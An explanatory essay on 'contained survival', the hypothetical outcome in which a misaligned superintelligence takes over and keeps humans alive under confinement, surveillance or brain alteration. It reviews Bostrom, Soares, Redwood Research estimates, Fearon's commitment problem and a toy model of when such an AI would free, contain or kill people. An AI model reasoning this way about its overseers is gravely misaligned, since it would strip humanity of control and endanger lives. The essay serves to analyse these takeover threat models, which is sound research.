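# Contained survival under a misaligned superintelligence: reserves, surveillance and engineered predictability

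## What contained survival is

Contained survival is a hypothetical outcome of a conflict between humanity and a far more capable artificial intelligence, in which the AI wins and people live on but cannot endanger it. For example, ten thousand people might live in a fenced town that they cannot leave. They eat well, see a doctor when they are ill, marry whom they please and run their own school, but none of them may own a computer or buy the parts for one. The AI reads their letters, listens in their kitchens and works out what each of them is likely to do next. When two neighbours start to plan something forbidden, it blocks the plan before either of them acts.

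The AI in this example is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning it is far more capable than all humans together and its goals differ from what people would want. The goals need not be cruel. An AI that cared only about building the largest possible telescope would count, because it would sacrifice the Earth to build one and almost nobody would want that.

The superintelligence is also a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, so the word does not imply tyranny. Contained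 survival depends on the AI's power to prevent threats, because defeated humans would have little strength of their own but might build a rival superintelligence. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, mentions this possibility among the reasons an AI might get rid of people altogether.

Contained survival follows a takeover, which Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The definition excludes cases where the AIs acquire that power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. People who survive a takeover are still disempowered. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) counts any of three outcomes as a takeover catastrophe: humanity loses control over its future, people lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or everyone dies. The town clearly suffers the first. The second is debatable,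 because its residents keep a good deal of individual agency (the power to shape their own lives) after losing their collective agency (the power to shape a common future).

Most writing on AI risk focuses on extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, and the chain in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity appears 14 times, from 12 speakers. One of its steps is that most possible goals have no place for humans. Contained survival shares nearly all of these steps but has a different ending, which requires the AI to have some reason to keep people alive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar expectation of extinction among those who warn of an AI beyond control. They hold that nobody can predict precisely what it would do, yet they tend to forecast an outcome incompatible with human life.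 These claims are compatible, but the unpredictability limits how confident anyone can be in the forecast and leaves open outcomes in which people survive.

### Three instruments

Confinement limits where people live and what they can get hold of there. It usually takes the form of a reserve, a bounded territory or habitat with limits on what residents may have, build or leave with. A resident who wants to build a rival superintelligence has no chips, no large power supply and no way to reach anyone who has them.

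Under monitoring, people keep their tools and the AI watches what they do with them. It learns enough from their speech, purchases and movements to recognise a dangerous project early, and then it steps in. It has to act quickly enough to stop the project before it succeeds.

In alteration, the AI uses drugs, surgery, genetic changes or upbringing to make dangerous wishes or skills rare among people. The aim is engineered predictability, which means changing people or their surroundings so that their behaviour stays harmless and the AI can forecast it.

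Monitoring and alteration both depend on predicting people. Another chain in *Why They Disagree*, from four speakers, includes the step that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings. A fence requires much less, because it holds even people whose thoughts the AI cannot read.

Confinement, surveillance and alteration of the residents can substitute for one another. A dangerous act succeeds only if somebody attempts it, finds the means and escapes notice until it is too late. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that somebody in the town sets out to build a rival superintelligence, a one-in-a-hundred chance that this person finds the means, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the AI then misses the attempt. The yearly risk is the product of these, one in a million. If surveillance improves until the AI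 misses only one attempt in ten thousand, the AI can open the fence and let the shops sell computers. Anyone who looks for the means will then find them, but the yearly risk will still be one in a million. If the AI instead alters the residents so that attempts become a hundred times rarer, it can take down the fence without improving surveillance, and the risk will again be the same.

This trade works only if the other controls stay as effective when one is loosened, and they may not. Computers in every house would give a plotter tools for fooling the monitors, and a fault in the AI's understanding of human minds would weaken both monitoring and alteration at once. An AI that worried about such faults might keep the fence even if it seemed redundant by the AI's own calculations.

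Physical confinement is a poor measure of how contained people are. Residents who may travel anywhere could be more closely controlled than residents behind a wall, and might not know it. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton could be virtually undetectable in daily life, acting only to subtly enforce certain background conditions. One such condition could be a ban on building a second superintelligence.

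### Containment, care and indifference

Two other outcomes can resemble contained survival. In one, the AI cares about people and uses rules and surveillance to keep them from hurting themselves. In the other, the AI neither fears people nor wants anything from them, and a community survives in a valley that the AI's machines happen not to need.

Contained survival differs from caretaking and indifference in what the AI would do if humans were no longer a danger to it. Suppose it learned for certain that nobody in the town could ever build a rival superintelligence or help one. An AI that had contained the residents for its own safety would no longer need the fence. A caretaker would keep the fence, because it was never for the AI's own protection. An AI that ignored people would carry on as before.

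Confinement alone does not settle whether a case counts as contained survival. Redwood Research describes an AI with only a very small motivation to keep humans alive, which might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing the survivors in a shelter. The shelter would confine them tightly, but its purpose would be to protect them from the AI's own industry, and they would need it even if they posed no threat to the AI. People whom an AI simply ignored would be worse off, because they would be safe only until its industry needed their land. On the same account, an AI with effectively all power and no motive at all to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

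An AI can also have mixed motives. It might ban computers because it fears a rival and ban motorcycles because it doesn't want people to die. The test therefore has to be applied to each rule separately, since only the computer ban would lapse if people became harmless.

The test also does not explain why the residents are alive. If the danger were gone, an AI with no other interest in humans might open the fence or clear the town for building land. Any case for contained survival therefore has to explain both why the AI spares people and why it does not leave them free.

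### The idea in fiction and in scenarios

The American writer Jack Williamson gave an early and unusually complete version of contained survival in his story "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Small black machines called humanoids open an agency in the town of Two Rivers under the slogan "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One great brain on a distant planet controls them all. A humanoid tells Underhill, who sells cruder robots, that human enterprise is no longer necessary and that he must sign his property over to them. When he drives through a stop light, another tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings, and that the town will need no police once every person is "completely supervised". Later, the humanoids forbid anything that might cause injury and operate on the brains of people who resist, leaving them content.

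The central brain controls people for the sake of human safety and happiness. By the test above this is care, since harmless people get the same treatment as everyone else. The case of Sledge, the inventor of the humanoids, is harder to classify. He tries to destroy the central brain with a beam from Underhill's town, but fails. The humanoids take him away for surgery, and he returns with no memory of his past life and says he is happy. The operation removes the brain's most capable enemy. A machine devoted to people can still contain some of them to protect itself, on the ground that it cannot look after anybody once it is destroyed.

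Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads Williamson's story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had appeared five years earlier. Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robot from a different angle rather than returning to the older theme of the hostile robot. A superintelligence's use of supervision and brain surgery would not reveal its motive, because a caretaker and a frightened conqueror could both use them.

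Seventy years later, the physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks. In six of them, somebody holds power over the rest of humanity in a way that bears on containment. The last column of the table applies the test to the motives in the summaries.

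| Outcome | Who controls | What for | If people became harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that openly runs society under strict rules | The good of the people, as most of them see it | Rules stay |
| Protector god | An AI that hides, so that many doubt it exists | Human happiness, including a feeling of control | Intervention stays |
| Zookeeper | An omnipotent AI that keeps some humans | Not stated by Conn | Depends on the motive |
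| Gatekeeper | A superintelligent AI | To prevent a second superintelligence | Interference ends |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state | To prevent any superintelligence | The ban loses its purpose |
| Conquerors | An AI that takes control and kills everyone | To remove a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | Only the first reason goes |

The zookeeper scenario looks most like the town. An omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. A summary of the book by the consultancy Innovation Vista groups this outcome with the friendly AIs that coexist with humans because they want to. "Friendly" seems the wrong word for an AI whose captives lament their fate, but if the grouping is right, the AI keeps the zoo because it wants people in it, and would keep it open however harmless they were. The zookeeper would then be a selfish or careless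 caretaker, and the zoo would resemble contained survival only in its living conditions.

In the 1984 outcome, humans are in control and no superintelligence exists. Yet the state bans certain kinds of AI research and watches everyone to enforce the ban, as a singleton afraid of a rival would. The state does this to protect humanity from a first superintelligence, whereas the singleton would be protecting itself from a second.

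The gatekeeper comes closest in motive. Its makers give it the goal of preventing another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary, and as a result technological progress stops for good. A misaligned superintelligence might also want to prevent a rival, but without any commitment to limiting its interference. It could confine a continent as a precaution. None of the twelve outcomes exactly describes an AI that judges humans to be a threat, as the conquerors may do, and responds by keeping them captive.

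### What kind of evidence there is

No misaligned superintelligence exists, so nobody can observe how one would treat a defeated humanity. Researchers can only draw on arguments, simple models, published scenarios and human precedents, which support different kinds of claims.

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the likelihood of a takeover depends on empirical questions about future technology, which philosophers are often poorly placed to answer. But they can work out what human disempowerment means and what would have to be true for AI power to cause it. Similarly, they can identify the conditions under which an AI would prefer to contain people, but they cannot establish by argument that those conditions will arise. Numerical estimates are personal judgements. For example, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living,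 in notes on a topic it calls very speculative.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that must choose between trading with humans and stealing from them, and then weakens the humans' position in steps. Humans first lose the ability to punish the AI, though rivals still compete with it for what humans produce. Then humans lose any way out as well. Even then, the AI takes only some of their output. In an extension, humans can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to live, because the AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. All of this depends on the AI wanting what people make. If its own machines made everything better and more cheaply, it would lose nothing when people stopped working, so the threat would not deter it.

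Scenarios show that an outcome is conceivable and help people decide whether they would want it, but how well known a scenario is doesn't indicate how likely it is. Tegmark ran an online vote on which of his twelve futures people preferred, and in an interview with IEEE Spectrum he objected to being asked what will happen.

Human precedents such as reservations, prisons and police states provide the only evidence of how real people behave when someone else holds nearly all the power, including how they get round the rules. But the human guards in those cases slept, took bribes and often needed their prisoners' labour. A superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses.

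## The danger humans would still pose, and the reasons to keep them alive

Contained survival requires that people stay dangerous after their defeat and that the AI have some reason to keep them alive, since killing them would also end the danger.

### What a defeated humanity could still do

*But why would the AI kill us?* by Nate Soares is about whether an AI indifferent to humanity might leave it alone. Soares argues mainly from resources. An AI could use the energy in plants, animals and people, and they would freeze anyway if it enclosed the sun to collect its light. This reasoning applies to harmless people as much as to dangerous ones. Soares adds that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stops it. People alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but a second one could be a real opponent. He expects that an AI would find it easier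 to kill people than to make everything it builds robust against whatever they produce next. In a footnote he says that killing also sounds much easier than monitoring, which would have to catch every such project while clever people tried to subvert it.

Unlike the first builders of superintelligence, the survivors would know that it is possible, and some would remember how people had made it. The AI could destroy every computer in a day, but it could not remove this knowledge without killing the people who have it or altering their minds. Confinement would leave these people alive but without the equipment to use what they know.

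A second superintelligence would threaten the first if it had different goals and could fight for them, whether or not it was friendly to humans. People who had already lost their future might gamble on one at odds they would have refused before the takeover.

Sabotage is a more immediate danger, but it would probably not last. Just after a takeover, the AI might still depend on power stations and spare-parts factories run by people, who could shut them down or damage them. This dependence would make people both most dangerous and most useful to the AI during this period. Redwood Research suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Once robots ran the power stations, the operators would be neither a threat nor necessary, so sabotage explains a few years of containment better than it explains a permanent reserve.

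The AI might also later meet a rival that humans had not built, such as an AI from another civilisation in space, and people inside its territory could help that rival. They could reveal the first AI's origins and goals, or damage its machines at a critical moment. Such help would decide the outcome only if the two powers were closely matched. Of the three dangers, a rival built by humans seems the most important, because that danger would remain after the robots take over and doesn't depend on an outside rival arriving.

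### Why a promise would not be enough

The survivors might offer a treaty under which they promise never to build another superintelligence and the AI leaves them free. The AI would have reason to refuse even if they were sincere.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things of value, there should usually be some division of the stakes that both states prefer to fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the same model to humans and AIs. In his numerical example, each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the stakes. Each can therefore expect 40 per cent from war, and any split that gives both more than that is better for both. Fearon argues that rational sides may still fight because they hide their strength or resolve and so misjudge each other. They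 may also fight because of a commitment problem, in which neither can trust the other to keep to a bargain that both would prefer to war.

A commitment problem can arise when one side is growing stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to prevent an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have gained by pressing harder there, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon judges that such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

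His model gives an exact condition for a preventive attack. Two sides divide a stake in every period, forever. The rising side has a chance p₁ of winning a war today and a higher chance p₂ from the next period on. War would cost the declining side a one-off amount c, where 1 is the value of the whole stake for one period. The declining side also discounts the future, multiplying a payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period that it has to wait. It does better to attack now if

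δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the growth in the rising side's chance of victory. The right side reflects the losses from war, and it is close to zero when δ is close to 1, because a patient party suffers those losses once and enjoys the result forever. Suppose humans are the rising side, with no chance of winning today, and the AI is the declining side. With invented values of 0.99 for δ and 0.1 for c, the right side is 0.00001. The AI then does better to attack if a rival superintelligence would give humans even about a one in 100,000 chance of winning.

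The model exaggerates the case for attack, because the AI in it can only fight or accept what the rising side demands. Its account of why promises fail is more useful here. In Fearon's version of preventive war, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side was stronger, even if it expects no later attack. An AI could be certain of surviving a contest with a rival and still want to prevent the rival from emerging, because the rival might force it to give up half the galaxy.

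Honesty would not solve the problem either. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, yet the promise fails because breaking it will later be more advantageous than keeping it. Even if an AI could read every mind in the town and found only sincere intentions, it would still have to consider what these people would do once a rival was within their reach. Real populations make the problem worse because, unlike the sides in Fearon's model, they are not single decision-makers. A human council could sign the treaty, but it could not guarantee the conduct of every engineer on Earth or of children not yet born.

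Small concessions carry the same risk. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Suppose the residents of a reserve ask for one small chip factory to make hearing aids. The factory might be harmless today, but it would strengthen their position when they made their next request.

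Fearon also notes that a rising side can have an incentive to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. Humans could back their promise by surrendering their chip factories. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports a related finding by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that if one state can fully observe another's military investments, it can deter the shift in power in advance, and the commitment problem does not cause war. Goldstein mentions a direct attack on a source of future power, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Israel did not have to destroy Iraq to do this.

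Taking away factories is a form of confinement, and observing every investment is a form of monitoring. States struggle to arrange either because no higher authority can enforce a deal between them. A singleton would have that authority over humans and could enforce the treaty itself, so the human promise would then add almost nothing to its safety. The commitment problem therefore explains why the AI would control humans instead of trusting them, but not why it would control them instead of killing them.

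### How the danger shrinks as the AI's lead grows

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills, because conflict does less harm to the stronger side as the gap in power widens. These models might still apply to a superintelligence that had just won, but a century later the gap would be much wider and they would fit far less well.

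Suppose a hidden group needs two years to turn a stock of chips into a dangerous rival AI. In the first months after the takeover, the first AI might have few robots and patchy surveillance, and it might depend on the same chip factories as the group. A century later, its machines might fill the solar system, while the rival would start in one basement. The rival might catch up in intelligence if there is a limit to how intelligent a machine can be and the first AI has already reached it, but it would still lack the factories and the energy. It could win only if some weapon let a small attacker destroy a much larger defender.

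Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated the danger from humans in a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks that killing most humans might help a weak AI prevail in a conflict, but that the benefit to a very powerful one would be negligible. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he wrote, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. Another commenter responded to Soares's point about monitoring by arguing that several superintelligent AI police for each human would use little energy compared with what keeps the human alive. These are guesses about machines nobody has built, but they make it hard to believe that an established superintelligence would have to kill people because it lacked the resources to watch them.

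Redwood Research argues that a weaker AI that had won without gaining total dominance might still feel slightly threatened, and might exterminate most people to improve its odds of keeping power. Humans would then pose the greatest danger when the AI was least able to contain them. By the time it could contain them reliably and with few resources, it would have less need to, and people would benefit only if they had survived the early period.

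### A slight concern for people

The second premise is that the AI has a reason to keep people, and how strong this reason must be depends on how much the AI would give up by keeping them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes published by Redwood Research, thinks it would mainly lose time. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so it would have to slow down to protect or shelter people. He expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year, which would forfeit well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. The fraction is tiny because the period of expansion is so long. If the resources within reach dwindled evenly over ten billion years, for example, a year's delay would forfeit one ten-billionth of them. Preserving the Earth would mean giving up more than sheltering its people would, but Greenblatt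 thinks the loss would probably still be under a billionth.

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He concludes that the argument depends on whether the AI cares about humans at all, because even a tiny preference would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods that most people do not believe in and treating fictional characters well. Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly care a little about the civilisation that created it, since preferences form in messy ways and few minds have simple, coherent ones. He adds that a tiny wish to see people dead would be just as decisive.

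Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to give an AI the goals its makers intend. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he thinks it would then build an optimised imitation instead of preserving the people who exist. He compares this with humans who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it to stop wild animals from suffering. On this view, an AI that was fond of humanity might fill a habitat with cheerful creatures who are not descended from anyone alive today.

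Another commenter under Soares's post suggests a motive that would be harder to satisfy with imitations. An AI shaped by human culture might respect other beings' boundaries without being fond of them. It would have no wish to create humans, but it would have a reason to spare those who already existed. It would also have some reason not to imprison them, so this motive fits contained survival less well than mild affection does.

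An AI's slight, ordinary concern for humans could explain both why it keeps them alive and why it doesn't let them go free. Suppose it would give up a billionth of its resources to keep them alive. If leaving them free carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a rival, the expected loss would be a millionth of its resources, a thousand times more than it was willing to give up. It would therefore keep them in a reserve.

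A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives a similar example in a comment on the Redwood Research page. In it, an AI counts each killing as a loss of 1 point, each star given to humans as a gain of 10 and each star it uses itself as a gain of 1,000. It would lose far more points by killing eight billion people than it could gain from the solar system, so it would delay its expansion to spare them. But it would give up 990 points for each further star it gave them, so it would provide only what they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy.

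Soares assigns a low probability to an outcome in which humanity is "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". A commenter who thinks survival much more likely argues that the AI could avoid both the confinement and the technological limits while giving up little. If that is right, a caring AI would not need a reserve, because its police could keep free people harmless. Those people would still live under total surveillance, which is another form of contained survival.

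### Aliens, simulators and a good reputation

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because it could one day meet aliens who did care. Redwood Research suggests that aliens might compensate an AI for having kept its makers alive. Aliens might also want to know how the AI had treated its makers before deciding whether to trade with it or fight it. If it had preserved them, it could point to them as evidence that it can live beside weaker beings. Killing them could not be undone if aliens later arrived, so sparing them keeps the AI's options open.

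This reasoning works even if the aliens do not exist, as long as the AI is uncertain enough about them to justify giving up a very small amount of resources. The same is true of simulators. Christiano imagines a civilisation that simulates AIs that falsely believe they have conquered their makers, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. If an AI that really had conquered its makers could not tell that it was not in such a test, as might be the case, it would have a reason to behave well.

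The weight an AI gave these possibilities would depend on how it made decisions. If it counted only the effects its acts cause, it would spare people only when it expected doing so to bring some benefit, such as trade with aliens who found out. If it instead considered what each choice was evidence for, it might take mercy as a sign that it would fare well, but it might take ruthlessness as one too if it believed that ruthless civilisations tend to win. The motive to spare people would be clearest for an AI that treated its choice as settling what all similar reasoners do, because by sparing its makers it would be choosing a universe in which AIs like itself show restraint towards the weak.

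Each step in this argument is open to doubt. The commenter under Greenblatt's notes points out that the aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, one that regrets the absence of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. Simulators might reward ruthlessness as easily as kindness. If keeping people alive takes almost no resources, doing so is little evidence of the AI's character, much as a billionaire who gives a beggar a coin has not shown that he is generous. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human minds to aliens, but it could do that by storing brain scans and letting the people die.

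Keeping people alive as a hedge would not guarantee that the AI treated them well, because distant observers would find it hard to tell contented people from people whom the AI had altered to look contented. If observers could tell, the AI would have a reason to make the reserve pleasant, and perhaps to avoid anything that looked like a prison. The AI would also have the strongest reason to hedge when people were harmless. If people might build a rival or side with the visitors, keeping them alive would carry its own risk, and the AI would have to weigh one uncertain danger against another.

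### A stake in what people produce

The previous section's economic model of an acquisitive AI comes from *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025). In that model, even an AI that humans can neither punish nor escape takes only part of their output, because people who lose everything they make will make less in future.

In each period the AI can trade with people, tax them or steal everything they have produced. Trading earns it the least, because it has to pay. Stealing everything earns S at first but only s in every later period, since people have lost the incentive to work. Taxing earns T every time, an amount between the two. With δ again standing for the AI's patience, taxing pays at least as well as stealing if

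δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. By stealing, the AI gains an extra 60 at once but loses 30 in every later period, so it will prefer to tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind to meet this condition easily, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He calls such an AI a rational autocrat. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or promise a fair hearing before it takes anything, if this led people to produce enough extra. He extends the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raised the slaves' long-run output.

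In a footnote, Thompson uses the principle of comparative advantage to defend the assumption that human output is worth having. An AI might be better than people at every task but still gain by leaving mundane work to them, because its computing power could be more valuable for designing nanomachines or planning star travel. The principle shows that the AI can gain by using people who already exist, but not that keeping them alive is the best use of the land and energy they need. A field that feeds one worker could instead hold solar panels, which might power several robots that each do more than the worker did. Soares makes the same objection when he says that an AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He notes that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car.

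Patience protects human workers only until the AI has a good substitute for them, and can then work against them. Suppose the tax on the town yields 40 units a year, and the AI could spend 500 units to replace the townspeople with machines that yield 60 a year. The extra 20 units a year would recover the expense in 25 years. An impatient ruler might keep collecting the tax, but one with a billion years ahead of it would clear the town.

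Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them and that they might bribe it to limit the pollution and other harm its projects cause. He does not explain what they could offer that the AI could neither make for itself nor take by force.

Keeping humans for their work is also hard to reconcile with containing them. The more an AI depends on skilled work, the more tools and education it must allow the workers, and some of these would help them build a rival. Farm labour would be safe to permit, but a superintelligence could probably automate it easily.

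Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares generalize the objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, an AI that loves symmetry would not need to keep humans, though humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, because it could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if its taste in symmetry required humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person or breed more symmetrical ones, and it would store them using as few resources as possible. People who wanted eggs did much the same to chickens, breeding them to lay faster and crowding them into factory farms. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same reasoning defeats plans to make an AI value people by making it value truth or beauty.

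The argument is strong against any motive that treats people as a means, and it makes extinction the likely result of such a motive and a farm the less likely one. A farm would be a bleak form of contained survival, in which people were bred and confined for production as well as safety. The argument does not apply to an AI that values existing people for their own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even a little care for people could keep them alive and well. Like Christiano, they think human survival depends mainly on whether the AI would care, but their answer is very different from his. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same companion, they accept that survival is possible but call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

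### Estimates of survival after a takeover

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts numbers on these considerations, assuming a takeover has happened. He estimates a chance of perhaps 85 per cent that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade with others who care. He then allows a chance of about 20 per cent that a small motive is not enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, several of them might be locked in an industrial race that none can risk slowing, or they might neglect so minor a goal, as human organisations often do. Multiplying 85 per cent by the remaining 80 gives about 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70, as the chance that AIs have a motive and that it is enough.

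He also gives a chance of perhaps 30 per cent that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. This lowers the risk of an insufficient motive from about 20 per cent to 15. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth, which helps a little more. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent, and two other causes of death raise the total.

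| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| A wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them | About 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No separate figure | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | No separate figure | About 25% | About 50% |

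The last row roughly combines the others. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

He counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent into someone extremely different, for example by rewiring their brains so that they approve of the change. His dead would therefore include some populations that were still biologically alive but that an AI had altered to make them harmless. His survivors also include people living under care, indifference or slavery, so the 75 per cent chance of avoiding extinction is not an estimate of contained survival.

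The result depends heavily on the first step, the chance that an AI would care even a little. Greenblatt puts it at 85 per cent, while the reader who proposed the points for stars and killings puts it at no more than 10 to 15. That reader gives 1 per cent to preferences from training, 1 per cent to bargains with humans in other branches of reality who solved alignment, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens. The figure for training is low mainly because an AI that had truly learned to care about people would probably not have taken over. Changing only the first number in Greenblatt's first multiplication, from 85 per cent to 12, lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from about 70 per cent to about 10.

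All these numbers are personal judgements, and Greenblatt's have changed considerably. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. When asked why it was so high, he said he felt more like one-third that day, and he later edited the comment to suggest about 20 per cent.

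## Why caution favours control, and when it favours killing

An AI that has taken over can leave the survivors free, contain them or kill them, and each policy could go badly wrong. Free people might build a rival superintelligence. Contained people might escape and build one. If the AI kills everyone, it may find out too late that it needed them, or that somebody more powerful objects to the killing.

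A small model lets us compare these risks. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, not an established result, and all but one of its values are invented.

### The loss from each policy

The model counts every loss as a share of everything the AI values, so a loss of 1 is total. Keeping humans alive costs the AI k, mostly because it has to slow its expansion. Containing them costs a further s for fences, monitors and the machines that run them. Their survival brings the AI a benefit b, which could come from a slight fondness for them, from trade or from a good reputation. Free humans have a chance p_F of ruining the AI's plans completely, and contained humans have a smaller chance p_C. Killing everyone costs nothing in the model, but there is a chance q that it proves a ruinous mistake. Finally, λ (lambda) is the extra weight that a cautious AI gives to a total loss. The three losses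 are:

- freedom: k − b + λp_F
- containment: k + s − b + λp_C
- killing: λq

The AI chooses the policy with the smallest loss, and a negative loss is a gain. A real choice would be more complicated, since an attempt to kill eight billion people might fail or start a fight.

Risk aversion means giving a chance of a large loss more weight than its average cost. An AI without it, which economists would call risk-neutral, treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything just like the certain loss of a millionth of what it has. A risk-averse AI would rather take the certain loss. Economists usually express this with a utility function that flattens as resources grow, so that each addition matters less than the one before. One standard form is

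u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where x is the share of its resources that the AI keeps, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures its risk aversion. As γ approaches 0, utility approaches x itself, and the AI becomes risk-neutral. With γ at 0.5, utility is 2√x, so the AI needs four times the resources to be twice as well off.

The value of λ comes from comparing a small certain loss with a small chance of total loss. The AI starts with x = 1, where the slope of the function is exactly 1, so giving up a small share c for certain lowers its utility by about c. Losing everything lowers its utility from 1/(1 − γ) to 0. A chance p of losing everything therefore lowers its expected utility by p/(1 − γ), which is as bad as giving up a share p/(1 − γ) for certain. Hence

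λ = 1/(1 − γ).

A risk-neutral AI has a λ of 1. λ is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. If γ reached 1, losing everything would be infinitely bad, so the model could not rank policies that all carry some chance of it.

An AI's caution would depend on what it wants. One that wants the largest possible telescope might value every tonne of metal equally, which would make it risk-neutral. Another might want a single excellent telescope that runs forever. It would gain very little from a second galaxy and lose everything it cares about if a rival switched the telescope off, so its λ would be high.

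The extra weight applies in full only to total loss. For an AI with γ = 0.9, losing everything counts as a loss of 10, but losing half counts as only about 0.67. Such an AI would greatly fear a rival that might destroy it but worry little about one that might force it to give up half the galaxy.

### Two examples

The examples set k, the cost of keeping people alive, at 10⁻⁹, though Redwood Research thinks the true figure is probably well below that. Containing people adds a tenth of k, so s is 10⁻¹⁰. Free humans have a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI (p_F = 10⁻⁶), and contained humans have a one-in-ten-billion chance (p_C = 10⁻¹⁰).

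Two hypothetical AIs share these figures. A cold AI gains nothing from human survival (b = 0) and puts q, the chance that killing everyone would ruin it, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A fond AI values human survival at 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice what it gives up to keep people alive, and puts q ten times lower, at 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The table gives their losses in billionths of everything they value.

| AI | λ | Freedom | Containment | Killing | Choice |
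|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1 | 1,001 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Kill |
| Cold | 2.75 | 2,751 | 1.375 | 1.375 | Tie |
| Cold | 10 | 10,001 | 2.1 | 5 | Contain |
| Fond | 1 | 999 | −0.8 | 0.05 | Contain |
| Fond | 18 | 17,999 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| Fond | 100 | 99,999 | 9.1 | 5 | Kill |

A risk-neutral cold AI kills everyone, but one cautious enough to have a λ above 2.75 contains them instead. Caution has the opposite effect on the fond AI, which contains people when it is risk-neutral and kills them once λ passes 18.

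Two conditions explain the pattern. Containment beats freedom if

λ(p_F − p_C) > s,

and it beats killing if

λ(q − p_C) > k + s − b.

With these figures, a risk-neutral AI would prefer containing people to freeing them unless containment took about ten thousand times more resources, and any caution strengthens that preference. If freedom were the only alternative to killing, both AIs would kill everyone at every level of caution, so with these numbers people survive only because the AI can contain them.

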